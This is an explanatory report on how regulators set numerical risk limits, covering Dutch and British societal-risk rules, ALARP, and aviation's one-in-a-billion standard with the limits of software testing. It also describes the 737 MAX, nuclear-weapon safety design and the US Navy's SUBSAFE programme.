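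Those people are under new pressure. In May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which told the NRC to revise all its regulations and set deadlines for its licensing decisions. In July 2026, the NRC proposed 17 further changes, including more risk-informed alternatives to fixed requirements. POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the changes would "strip out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism". He hoped to send the commissioners a final version around the end of the year.

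Other changes under the order are already final. In October, the NRC allowed applicants to reuse test data and analyses from reactors that the Departments of Energy and Defense had authorised. Supporters such as the Heritage Foundation and the reactor developer Valar Atomics considered the traditional route slow and expensive. Opponents feared that the rule could bypass independent civilian oversight, and the Union of Concerned Scientists was among the sceptics, as FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports. The NRC replied that it would still review every application independently and that its safety standards had not changed. A rule published in November sets strict deadlines for hearings in which opponents contest a licence, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026).

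But independent review takes experienced staff, and the NRC has been losing them. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the most senior people were leaving and that "interns and fellows" would replace them. The NRC is also narrowing the work of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of outside experts that has reviewed reactor safety since the AEC's time. Under a rule issued on 17 November, the committee would concentrate on "novel or noteworthy" issues and stop regularly reviewing the NRC's safety research, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supports the change, which will take effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections. New reactor designs will probably still count as novel, but the committee will have less say over the research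 that supplies data and methods for their risk estimates. In 1979, the NRC partly blamed inadequate outside review for the problems of the Reactor Safety Study.

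## How do regulators decide what probability of death is low enough?

The NRC's 1986 safety goals limited reactor risk to a small share of the risks Americans already faced. British engineers had begun looking for a limit two decades earlier. In 1967, F. R. Farmer of the UK Atomic Energy Authority objected to dividing reactor accidents into "credible" ones, which designers had to guard against, and "incredible" ones, which they could ignore. Accidents range continuously from fairly common to extremely rare, and he saw no logical place to divide them. He drew a graph of yearly frequency against the size of a radioactive release and put a sloping line across it. Releases below the line would be acceptable, and the slope meant that a release ten times larger had to be about thirty times rarer.

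Farmer's line limited releases rather than deaths. Beattie (1975) calculated the highest risk that a reactor within the line would pose to any one member of the public, and suggested it would be negligible. Regulators of dangerous industries now usually consider separately how much risk one person may face and how often an accident may kill many people.

### Individual and societal risk

*Individual risk* is the chance per year that an accident kills a particular person. Analysts multiply the yearly frequency of the accident by the chance that it kills someone at a given spot. TU Delft's textbook chapter *Safety Standards* explains that Dutch rules define this risk for an imaginary person who stands unprotected in one place all year. The risk therefore depends on the place, not on who is there, and planners can draw it on a map like height contours. *Societal risk* is the frequency of accidents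 that kill many people, whoever they are.

Suppose a chlorine depot stands at the edge of a town (all its figures are invented). A leak, expected 4 times in a million years, would kill 12 people. A rupture of the main tank, expected once in a million years, would kill 200. Someone in the nearest house has a 10% chance of dying in the leak and a 30% chance of dying in the rupture, so the individual risk there is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 in a million per year. The depot therefore meets the Dutch limit for houses, 1 in a million per year, even though a single accident could kill 200 people.

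The opposite can happen in open country. If a remote plant explodes once in 10,000 years on average, and each of the three people in the only farmhouse nearby has an even chance of dying in the explosion, their individual risk is 50 in a million a year. That is 50 times the individual limit, but an explosion could kill at most three neighbours.

### How to read an F-N curve

Regulators show societal risk on an F-N curve, where F is the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people. To find F for ten deaths, an analyst adds the frequencies of all accidents that would kill at least ten people. The curve therefore falls or stays level as N increases. Both scales are usually logarithmic because the deaths and frequencies cover wide ranges.

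The Dutch guideline for F is 1 in 1,000 divided by N squared, which gives 1 in 100,000 per year for ten deaths and 1 in 10 million per year for a hundred. The depot compares with the guideline as follows.

| Deaths (N) | Accidents that kill at least N | F, per million years | Guideline, per million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Leak and rupture | 5 | 10 |
| 12 | Leak and rupture | 5 | 6.9 |
| 13 | Rupture | 1 | 5.9 |
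| 100 | Rupture | 1 | 0.1 |
| 200 | Rupture | 1 | 0.025 |

The depot's curve has two steps and crosses the guideline at about 32 deaths. At 200 deaths, it is 40 times the guideline. The owner could meet the guideline by making the rupture 40 times rarer, or by storing little enough chlorine that a rupture would kill at most 31 people.

### What the square assumes

Because the guideline divides by N squared, an accident with ten times as many deaths must be a hundred times rarer. If it divided by N, the larger accident would only have to be ten times rarer, and TU Delft calls such a line "risk neutral". A plant that just meets the guideline with a ten-death accident causes an average of one death in 10,000 years, while one that just meets it with a hundred-death accident causes an average of one in 100,000 years, so the guideline counts each death in the larger accident ten times as much.

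The guideline lowers the allowed probability of an accident with the square of the number of deaths, usually on the grounds that the public minds one disaster with 1,000 deaths more than 1,000 accidents with one death each. A Dutch advisory committee on flood defences proposed a more exact rule, which would limit the average number of deaths per year across the country plus three times the standard deviation, which measures how much the toll varies from year to year. Suppose 1,000 plants each just meet the guideline with a ten-death accident. Together they cause an average of 0.1 deaths a year, with a standard deviation of 1. If they just meet it with hundred-death accidents instead, the average falls to 0.01, but the standard deviation is still 1 because the guideline uses the square.

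This reasoning reproduces the Dutch guideline only for a particular number of plants and a particular national limit. If the country had 4,000 plants instead of 1,000, the same formula would make each plant's limit four times stricter, even though nothing about the plant or its neighbours had changed.

The Netherlands has not applied the extra weight consistently either. The thesis *How safe is safe enough?* points out that the criterion for chemical plants gives extra weight to large accidents, while the cost-benefit analyses for Dutch flood defences count every death equally. A flood can kill far more people than most chemical accidents, so if public dread of disasters justifies the square, it is odd to leave it out for floods.

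According to TU Delft, authorities had to justify accepting a plant whether its risk was above or below the guideline, so exceeding it never automatically ruled a plant out.

### The British limits

Britain's scheme has two limits for individual risk instead of one. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national safety regulator, first set it out for nuclear power stations in 1988 and later extended it to other hazards. The limits for members of the public appear in HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001:

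| Yearly risk of death | HSE's term | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 in 10,000 | Unacceptable | The activity must become safer or stop, except in exceptional cases |
| Between the two | Tolerable | The risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) |
| Below 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable | HSE does not usually ask for more, though owners must still take reasonably practicable precautions |

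The upper limit for workers is 1 in 1,000. HSE describes all these figures as guidelines and says that the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999–2000, for example, about 1 in 13,000 workers in farming, forestry and related industries died at work, well within the limit. HSE first expects owners to follow established good practice, whatever the calculated risk, so a machine that needs a guard must have one even if it runs for only a few minutes.

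HSE also limits societal risk. It considers an industrial site intolerable if an accident killing 50 or more people is likely more than once in 5,000 years. The Dutch guideline for 50 deaths is once in 2.5 million years, which is 500 times stricter. The chlorine depot would kill 50 or more people once in a million years, so it breaches the Dutch guideline but is well inside the British limit.

Part of this gap arises because the two countries use their figures differently. The British figure is the highest risk HSE would tolerate at an existing site, and the owner must still reduce the risk below it wherever reasonably practicable. HSE is stricter about new housing near a hazardous plant, because refusing permission costs much less than protecting or moving existing houses. It advises against most significant housing developments where the individual risk exceeds 10 in a million per year.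 Even so, the two neighbouring countries chose very different numbers despite having similar industries and engineering knowledge.

Owners can also apply the limits to the wrong thing. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues argue in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* that industry often misuses them. For example, HSE's societal limit applies to a whole site. If an owner checked each possible accident against it separately, ten accidents could each pass while their combined risk exceeded the limit several times over.

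### Paying for safety in the middle band

The ALARP test comes from *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment quoted in HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*. An owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may leave out a precaution only if that burden is in "gross disproportion" to the risk. The owner must therefore still take a precaution whose burden slightly outweighs its benefit.

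HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* works through an example. An explosion at a chemical plant would kill 20 people and injure 340, and analysts expect it once in 100,000 years. The plant will run for another 25 years. HSE valued preventing one death at £1,336,800 in 2003, so the benefit of preventing the deaths is

20 × £1,336,800 × 0.00001 × 25 = £6,684

Preventing the injuries adds about £2,600, for a total of £9,283. HSE then multiplies this total by a *disproportion factor* to weight the comparison in favour of safety. HSE considers a factor above 10 unlikely here, so the company might reasonably have to spend up to about £93,000 to eliminate the risk of explosion.

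Suppose a new shut-off system would prevent the explosion for £60,000. The company should install it, even though it costs more than six times the calculated benefit. The company would not have to install a £2 million system. A £200,000 system is harder to judge. It costs about 22 times the benefit, but HSE warns that the inputs may be uncertain by a factor of 3 or more. If the explosion were three times as likely as the analysts thought, the most the company could be required to spend would rise to about £280,000, and it would have to install the system. HSE says that a result this close is not compelling evidence against a precaution.

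The choice of factor matters as much as the frequency. HSE has no formula for when a safety measure's cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit, but its nuclear inspectors started from a factor of up to 3 for workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. Owners cannot use a cost-benefit analysis to avoid a legal duty or justify an intolerable risk. They also cannot use one to justify omitting good practice, unless they show that an alternative works at least as well.

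The test is now under political pressure. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) argued that companies and regulators applied ALARP too cautiously and neglected the cost of delay. It called for the government, not individual regulators, to define the national standard for tolerable risk. In its reply, *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), the UK government kept the tolerability framework but promised a panel to examine how the nuclear industry applies it. The government also planned to define "grossly disproportionate" in law, with any changes final by the end of 2026. The definition is meant for the nuclear industry, but Nail, in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* (2025), expected the recommendation to have important consequences for safety law well beyond that industry.

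### How three accidents changed the rules

On 1 June 1974, a temporary pipe failed at a chemical plant at Flixborough in northern England. The escaping vapour exploded and killed 28 workers. The plant stood in open country, and few staff were there because it was a Saturday. The explosion drew attention to places where a similar accident could kill many more people, such as Canvey Island in the Thames estuary, where tens of thousands lived close to oil and gas installations. In 1978 and 1981, HSE published estimates of the combined risk to Canvey residents from all the installations.

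HSE's societal limit comes from those studies. Parliament discussed them, and ministers judged that the risk at Canvey, after improvements, was just tolerable. HSE based its figure of 50 deaths in 5,000 years on the risk ministers had accepted. The figure therefore comes from a political decision about one place, and HSE warns that it may not suit very different dangers, such as a burst dam or a crush in a stadium.

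Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, exploded on 6 July 1988 after workers started a pump whose relief valve had been removed for maintenance. The fire spread when pipelines carrying gas to and from other platforms burst, and 167 people died. Smoke killed many of them in the accommodation block, where they had gathered to wait for rescue.

In 1990, Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended that the operator of every offshore installation submit a safety case, a documented argument, with evidence, that the installation is safe enough for its stated use. Operators of onshore chemical plants already had to submit similar reports. Cullen also wanted offshore operators to use PRA to show that a refuge on the platform would survive long enough for people to escape. Regulations followed in 1992. Under the standard HSE adopted, accidents should cause the refuge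 to fail too early no more than about once in 1,000 years.

Before Piper Alpha, an operator could largely satisfy the government by complying with detailed rules on equipment. Under the new system, the operator had to identify possible disasters itself and explain why its precautions were enough. The calculation was part of that explanation, but a low probability did not excuse an operator from providing a working refuge.

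France changed how it planned land use around dangerous plants after ammonium nitrate exploded at a fertiliser factory in Toulouse on 21 September 2001, killing 31 people and injuring thousands. Authorities had mainly considered how far the effects of a severe accident would reach. This gave owners little reward for prevention, because a better alarm or a second valve makes an explosion less likely but no smaller. Under a 2003 law and the rules that followed, owners also had to estimate the probability of accidents. A 2005 order set five probability classes, from more than once in 100 years to less than once in 100,000 years. Authorities consider an accident's class, its severity and how quickly it would develop, and they can restrict new building or require the purchase of existing homes.

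Germany kept a rule based on consequences. Its Commission on Process Safety recommends separating new industrial areas from housing by 200 to 1,500 metres, depending on the substances the plants may hold. Where planners know the details of a plant, specialists calculate the distance using a standard accident, typically a leak through a hole as wide as a 25-millimetre pipe, without estimating how often the leak would happen.

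German specialists give several reasons for this. The law already requires owners to use the best available safety technology, whatever the calculated frequency of an accident, and the distance provides protection if that technology fails. Many specialists also doubt that general failure statistics are good enough to predict the frequency of an accident at a particular plant. A numerical limit would also require the state to say how many deaths it accepts, which German governments have been reluctant to do.

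### Can arithmetic settle an ethical question?

A common objection to risk limits is that they make a moral decision look like a calculation. Whether a company may expose its neighbours to a chance of death seems to depend on their consent, on whether they benefit from the plant, and on whether the company could have avoided the risk. A yearly risk figure, such as 1 in a million, doesn't measure any of these factors.

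Some limits do try to account for consent and benefit. The Dutch flood committee started from 1 in 10,000, roughly the yearly risk that a young man dies in traffic, and multiplied it by a "policy factor". According to TU Delft, the factor is 100 for mountain climbing, which people choose for their own enjoyment, and 0.01 for a factory that others impose on them. Multiplying 1 in 10,000 by 0.01 gives the Dutch limit of 1 in a million. But nobody calculated the 0.01, and the committee assumed that existing accident rates show what society accepts, when people may put up with a dangerous road only because nobody asked them. The British figure based on Canvey has a similar weakness, although Parliament did at least discuss that risk.

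HSE's upper limit is based on *equity*, the idea that everyone has a right to a certain level of protection whatever the benefits to others. The cost test in the middle band is based mainly on *utility*, the balance of costs and benefits. HSE also lets public concern override both. For example, after four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, Britain began licensing providers of adventure activities, even though the historical risk of death was low.

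Defenders of numerical limits reply that rules without numbers also allow some deaths but leave the number unstated. The German distances, for example, are based on gas escaping from a 25-millimetre hole, but a tank can split open completely, and the gas would then travel much further. Planners who use the smaller hole have judged the larger accident too unlikely to plan for. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court came close to acknowledging such judgements in 1978, when it held in a case about a reactor at Kalkar that the state cannot exclude every danger, and that citizens must bear the risks that remain beyond "practical reason".

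This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that avoiding numbers avoids the moral problem. Stating the limits also makes them easier to challenge, since nobody could have noticed the 500-fold gap between the British and Dutch figures if they had not been written down. But a number may still be an unfair way to decide. A resident who never agreed to live beside a chlorine depot can reasonably object to a risk of 0.7 in a million if the owner could cheaply remove it. The ALARP test addresses that objection better than a single limit does, because it requires the owner to reduce the risk further where reasonably practicable.

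A numerical limit also gives owners a reason to revise their risk calculations. *Groepsrisico chemie sterk afgenomen*, a report by the Dutch environment ministry (VROM), examined why the calculated societal risk around chemical companies fell between 2001 and 2006. Nearly half the companies had reduced the danger, for example by storing less. In a third of the cases, however, the calculated risk fell below the guideline because analysts used different, newer or more refined methods. Those methods may have been more accurate, but using them did not make people living nearby safer.

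Dutch officials also found the guideline hard to use. According to a summary by the Ministerie van VROM, two advisory councils said that many people struggled to understand societal risk, partly because it is a curve and not a single number. A new planning law took effect on 1 January 2024. *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid*, a guide from NIPV, the Dutch public safety institute, explains that authorities still check individual risk, but zones for fire, explosion and toxic gas replace the test for societal risk. The zones show where people inside buildings may lack enough protection if an accident happens. *Aanpassing berekeningswijze aandachtsgebieden* (2023), a government note, says that local authorities should weigh that danger openly when they plan an area.

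The Netherlands has thus moved some way towards planning by consequences, while France moved towards planning by probabilities. But a municipal rule in the Rotterdam region, published in the official municipal gazette (Gemeenteblad, 2026), still defines "elevated" societal risk as risk above the old guideline.

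## What do engineers do when no test could confirm the required probability?

If a failure condition on an aircraft could kill several people, aviation regulators require its average probability to be no more than about one in a billion per flight-hour. A failure condition is a state of the aircraft, such as the loss of all flight controls, that results from one or more failures or errors. No manufacturer can check this limit by testing. Engineers who face such a limit need other grounds for confidence, and civil aviation, the American nuclear weapons programme and the US Navy have found different ones.

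### Where one in a billion comes from

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies American aircraft. Its guidance for manufacturers, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), traces the limit to the British regulators who certified Concorde. In the 1960s, they estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight-hours and that an aircraft's own systems caused roughly 10% of them. They concluded that a new aircraft's systems should cause less than one severe accident per 10 million flight-hours.

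To check that directly, analysts would have had to add up every hazard on the aircraft, which the regulators found impractical. They assumed instead that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions, and gave each an equal share:

1/1,000,000 × 10% ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000 per flight-hour

Nobody had counted the 100 conditions. If an aircraft had 1,000 of them, each exactly at the limit, its systems alone would cause severe accidents as often as all causes together did in the 1960s.

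The FAA adopted the British approach in 1982. Its *AC 25.1309-1* explained that aircraft had become so complex that engineers could not always judge the effects of a failure from conventional analysis, tests and past experience. The limit has not changed since, although it is less extreme than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated that if a failure's probability were exactly at the limit, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of suffering it. With 100 different failures at the limit, the fleet would suffer about ten such accidents.

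Less severe failures may happen more often. The table also gives the level of care that DO-178C, a standard for writing software, requires for each class.

| Class | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight-hour | Software level | Objectives the developer must meet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
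| Hazardous | Crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few deaths | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A | 71 |

The FAA requires more than a low calculated probability for approval. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is, and the FAA will not accept a calculated probability of one in a billion if experience indicates that the failure can happen. But because data on component failures are imprecise, it may still accept a calculated result slightly over the limit, such as three in a billion.

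### Why testing cannot confirm it

To be 99% confident that a failure's rate is below one in a billion, a manufacturer must test for so long that an aircraft with a higher rate would have had less than a 1% chance of getting through without a failure. For a test of *T* hours, the formula used earlier for the water tank gives:

e^(−*T*/1,000,000,000) = 0.01, so *T* ≈ 4.6 billion hours

One billion hours is about 114,000 years, and the test would take a single aircraft flying day and night about 525,000 years. A thousand aircraft would need about 525 years.

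Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result using Bayesian reasoning. Someone who starts with no opinion about a system and then sees it run for some time without failing should give it a 50% chance of running that long again without failing. After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another billion failure-free hours is about 1 in a million. Anyone who is confident of a billion hours after such a short test must have been confident before it started, and Littlewood and Strigini insist that this earlier confidence needs a scientific basis.

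For hardware, engineers can often use a fault tree to calculate the probability from failure rates that they can test. Suppose an aircraft has two hydraulic pumps, and each fails once in 100,000 hours. The manufacturer can confirm that rate with 460,000 failure-free hours, shared among many copies of the pump. If the two pumps fail independently, both will fail during the same one-hour flight about once in 10 billion flights. But the tests support only the rate for one pump, and a shared cause of failure could make the true probability much higher, as it did for the cooling plant.

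### Why software is harder

Software does not wear out. Butler and Finelli point out in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that a fault in a program is present from the start and does harm only when a particular input triggers it. A second computer running the same program gives no protection because it contains the same fault. If a flight-control program processes 10 inputs a second, it can fail on only about one input in 360 trillion to have a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight.

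Some engineers hoped to show such reliability by measuring how quickly a program improves as programmers remove its faults. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, tried this with data from an earlier experiment. After programmers removed the first fault from one program, it still failed on 98% of inputs. After the sixth, it failed on 0.08%. If the trend continued, removing 23 faults would make the program reliable enough, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of running it.

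Reliability improves more slowly as testing continues because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. In a military-style command and control system described by Littlewood and Strigini, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. In another group of large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, which might be worse than the old one.

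Another proposal was to have separate teams write versions of the same program and use the majority answer. Suppose three versions run once a second, and each gives a wrong answer once in a million runs. If their errors are independent, at least two will be wrong on the same run about once in 100 million hours. Each version's error rate is high enough to measure, so the calculation seems to avoid the need for impossible tests.

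Programmers who have never met can still make the same mistake. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that versions can fail together even if the teams share no mistaken ideas, because some inputs are harder to handle than others.

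For example, suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, and that each version gets a tenth of those wrong and makes no other errors. Each version then fails on 1 input in 1,000. If two versions failed independently across all inputs, both would fail on 1 input in a million. But if their failures are independent only among the hard inputs, both fail on a hundredth of those, which is 1 input in 10,000 overall, or a hundred times as many.

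Testing cannot rule out rare shared failures either. If two versions failed together once in 10 million hours, testers could run them for 100 years and probably never see a shared failure. Anyone who then assumed that the versions failed independently could calculate that the system was hundreds of times safer than it was. Experiments show that separate versions improve reliability, so they are still worth having, but nobody can calculate the improvement well enough to support a failure probability of one in a billion.

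These arguments don't apply to all software. By Butler and Finelli's figures, a program that receives one input a day could be tested to the aviation standard in about 16 months, if each test took a tenth of a second and the testers always knew the right answer. Less demanding limits are easier to confirm. If an emergency shutdown system may fail 1 time in 10,000 when needed, about 46,000 realistic tests without a failure would give 99% confidence that it meets this limit. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that those who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

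Requirements have become stricter in some industries. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, note that the protection system of Britain's Sizewell B reactor was allowed to fail once in every 10 million times it was needed. The limit for a newer British reactor design was once in a billion.

### Certifying the work instead of the result

DO-178C, published by the standards body RTCA in 2011, describes how developers should write and check aircraft software. The software's level depends on the possible consequences of a failure and determines what the developers must do. At the higher levels, they must trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and someone other than the programmer must verify much of the work. This tracing is difficult for AI software because its behaviour comes from training rather than from lines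 of code that a programmer wrote for a purpose.

The levels also differ in how thorough the testing must be. Suppose a program should allow reverse thrust only if the wheels are on the ground *and* the throttle is at idle, but the programmer has written *or*. At level B, the tests must include a case where the program allows reverse thrust and one where it doesn't. A test with both conditions true and another with both false would be enough, and the faulty program would pass both. At level A, the tests must also show that each condition can change the result by itself. One of those tests would have the throttle at idle while the aircraft was in the air, and the faulty program would wrongly allow reverse thrust.

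DO-178C doesn't assign a failure rate to software at any level, so an analyst can't use a program's compliance with level A to justify entering "one in a billion" in a fault tree. The fault tree contains probabilities for sensors and electronics, while the case for the program depends on how carefully people developed it.

In Littlewood and Strigini's unkind summary of this position, regulators demand a very low failure probability, recognise that nobody can prove it, and adopt "some other, insufficient method of certification". They admit that some readers called this a caricature. They object that following good practice does not show how reliable the result is, and that the industry has collected little evidence on how much each practice helps. Even if a company's method had produced ten ultra-reliable programs out of ten, someone with no prior opinion should still give the eleventh a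 1-in-12 chance of falling short.

Some engineers disagree with Littlewood and Strigini because they think that putting probabilities on design faults wastes money and encourages self-deception. They want better development practices instead. Others object that if nobody can demonstrate a failure probability of one in a billion, regulators were right not to ask for a demonstration. Littlewood and Strigini reply that choosing between two sets of practices is already a question about probability, because the choice depends on which leaves less chance of an accident.

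They also suggest that evidence of good practice is better used as evidence that a program contains no dangerous faults at all. If engineers had good reason to be 95% sure of that, the chance that the program would ever cause a catastrophe would be at most 5%, however long the fleet flew. This is less than the 10% that the one-in-a-billion limit allows over the life of a large fleet. But the two figures are not equivalent, because a dangerous fault, if present, might cause many accidents before anyone corrected it.

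The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) recommended that developers begin with an explicit claim about what a system will do and under what conditions, since no system is dependable in every respect. A program can meet all its written requirements and still cause an accident if the requirements are wrong.

### The assumption about pilots in the 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, than earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose down in those conditions. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

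In its safety analysis, Boeing classed an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major". It assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds. The classification allowed such a failure to happen as often as once in 100,000 flight-hours and to result from a single faulty sensor. If Boeing had classed the failure as catastrophic, the rule against single failures would have prohibited the design.

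On 29 October 2018, a false sensor reading set off MCAS on Lion Air Flight 610, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea. Another false reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which crashed on 10 March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. Both crews faced several alarms at once, and MCAS could activate again after they corrected it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, found that Boeing had tested its assumption about how pilots would respond in a simulator without reproducing those alarms. A congressional inquiry found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond in a 2012 simulation and had judged the result catastrophic.

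More accurate failure rates would not have corrected this error, because the assumption about pilots led to the wrong limit.

In December 2018, after the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix, MCAS could cause about 15 fatal accidents over the life of the fleet, even if 99 out of 100 crews responded correctly. The FAA had already told pilots how to respond, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came three months later. The public learned of the estimate only in December 2019, at a congressional hearing.

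The FAA still doesn't ask manufacturers to calculate the probability of pilot error, which it says is "not currently considered feasible". If pilots can recognise a failure and the response doesn't overload them, the analyst may assume that they will respond correctly. Otherwise the manufacturer must change the task or the system. Nuclear analysts would assign an error probability to the same action. Their estimate may be poor, but reviewers can see from it that the operator can fail, whereas the aviation method assumes that pilots always perform a reasonable task.

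After the crashes, Congress told the FAA to emphasise clear documentation of failures and of how quickly pilots respond to them. Under the 2024 guidance, which carries out that instruction, manufacturers should check their assumptions with pilots and human-factors specialists, and may need simulator or flight tests in complicated cases.

### The 2024 rule on hidden failures

*System Safety Assessments* (2024), an FAA rule that took effect on 26 September, deals mainly with latent failures. A *latent failure* is one that nobody notices when it happens, such as a backup valve that breaks while the main valve is still working. The FAA acknowledged that its earlier rules allowed it to certify an aircraft that could fly with a latent failure and crash after one more failure.

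Suppose a backup valve breaks unnoticed once in a million hours, and mechanics check it every 10,000 hours. It will be broken about 0.5% of the time on average. If the main valve fails once in 5 million hours, both will be broken about once in a billion hours, which meets the limit. But at any moment, about 1 aircraft in 200 is flying with only its main valve working.

Manufacturers must now eliminate such hidden failures where practical and otherwise limit how long they can last. One method the FAA accepts is to multiply the failure rate by the time between checks and keep the result at 1 in 1,000 or less. For the backup valve, the result is 1 in 100, which is above that limit, so mechanics would have to check it every 1,000 hours. The rule protects passengers on an aircraft with a hidden failure, whose added risk doesn't show up in an average over the whole fleet.

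### Nuclear weapons that fail safely

Two accidents with American bombers in the 1960s scattered plutonium without causing a nuclear explosion, at Palomares in Spain in 1966 and near Thule in Greenland in 1968. In 1968, Carl Walske, who chaired the committee that linked the military with the Atomic Energy Commission, set numerical limits for new weapons. Under the *Walske criteria*, the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion before anyone sent the signal to prepare the weapon for use had to be no more than:

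- 1 in a billion over a weapon's lifetime, in normal storage and handling
- 1 in a million for each accident, such as a fire or a plane crash

The United States had about 30,000 nuclear weapons at the time. If each had only just met the first limit, the chance of at least one exploding in normal conditions during its lifetime would have been about 1 in 33,000.

The record of real accidents could not confirm the second limit. The Defense Department has listed 32 serious accidents involving nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980, none of which caused a nuclear explosion. Even if each had carried a 5% chance of one, the chance of no explosion in all 32 would have been about 1 in 5. The record is even weaker evidence about complete weapons, because some of the bombs did not have their nuclear cores installed.

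Designers had previously relied on guesses about how a weapon would behave in a fire. Some assumed, for example, that melting solder would break the electrical circuits. Engineers at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the weapons' electrical systems, found that fire could also create new connections, because a charred circuit board can conduct electricity. They decided to base safety on a few physical principles that would hold in almost any accident.

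*Isolation* means putting the parts that set off the explosion behind a barrier that keeps out electricity. The barrier has a normally closed gateway, called a strong link, to let in the signal to detonate. *Incompatibility* means that the strong link opens only for a signal unlike anything an accident would produce. The signal is typically a particular sequence of 24 pulses of two kinds, one of about 17 million possible sequences. A short circuit is more likely to produce a steady current or a regular pattern than the correct sequence.

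The barrier and the strong link would eventually fail in a hot enough fire. *Inoperability* means that a weak link, another part the weapon needs to explode, fails first. The weak link might be a capacitor that stops holding a charge at a temperature the strong link can still withstand. Designers place the weak link and strong link close together so that a fire is unlikely to heat one without the other.

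Sandia cannot burn a million weapons to check the limit, so the design relies on physical properties that engineers can test. For example, they can heat a capacitor and a strong link in a furnace to see which fails first. Going from those tests to "one in a million" still requires judgement, since a crash might crush the barrier in a way the designers did not foresee. But an engineer can challenge the argument at a particular point, which is difficult with a number that comes from many uncertain failure rates.

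The limits did not make older weapons safer. In 1990, 22 years after Walske's letter, a panel led by the physicist Sidney Drell told Congress that only about half the weapons in the stockpile had these features.

### Submarines certified without probabilities

The submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep dive on 10 April 1963, killing all 129 people on board. The Navy concluded that a pipe joint had probably failed and let in seawater. The reactor shut down, and the system for blowing water out of the ballast tanks did not bring the submarine to the surface. Later that year, the Navy created the SUBSAFE programme to keep water out of its submarines and to make sure they could surface if any got in.

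SUBSAFE requires what the Navy calls *objective quality evidence*, a record of facts that someone else can verify, rather than setting a limit on the probability of sinking. For a pipe joint exposed to the sea, the records would show what the metal was made of, who welded it, whether that person was qualified, and what the inspection found. If a record is missing, the Navy does not assume the joint is sound, so inspectors may have to examine it again or the shipyard may have to replace it. The Navy keeps these records up to date through every repair, and auditors from outside the submarine's own programme check them.

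The Navy usually cites SUBSAFE's record as evidence for the program. Sixteen American submarines sank from causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years. No SUBSAFE-certified submarine has sunk since. USS Scorpion sank in 1968 with 99 men on board, but the submarine was not certified, and the Navy had postponed some of its safety work.

How impressive this is depends on which earlier losses count. If SUBSAFE made no difference and losses were equally likely in any year up to 2026, the chance that all of them would fall before the programme began is as follows.

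| Earlier losses counted | Period before SUBSAFE | Chance that all fell in that period |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 non-combat losses | 48 years | About 1 in 670,000 |
| The 3 peacetime losses after 1945 | 18 years | About 1 in 90 |
| Thresher only | 18 years | About 1 in 4.5 |

The first row compares modern submarines with the much more primitive ones of the 1920s. The second includes USS Cochino, which sank in 1949 after a battery fire and explosions, and USS Stickleback, which sank in 1958 after a collision. SUBSAFE was not mainly designed to prevent either kind of accident. The third row is the closest comparison, but a rate of one accident in 18 years would mean only about 3.5 similar losses in the 63 years since, and a rate based on one accident is very uncertain. The calculation also ignores that the fleet shrank and that design and navigation improved. The record is therefore consistent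 with a large benefit from SUBSAFE, but is not enough to measure that benefit.

Individual accidents provide better evidence. In January 2005, USS San Francisco hit an undersea mountain at high speed. One sailor died, but the inner hull held and the submarine surfaced, the two outcomes the programme is meant to achieve.

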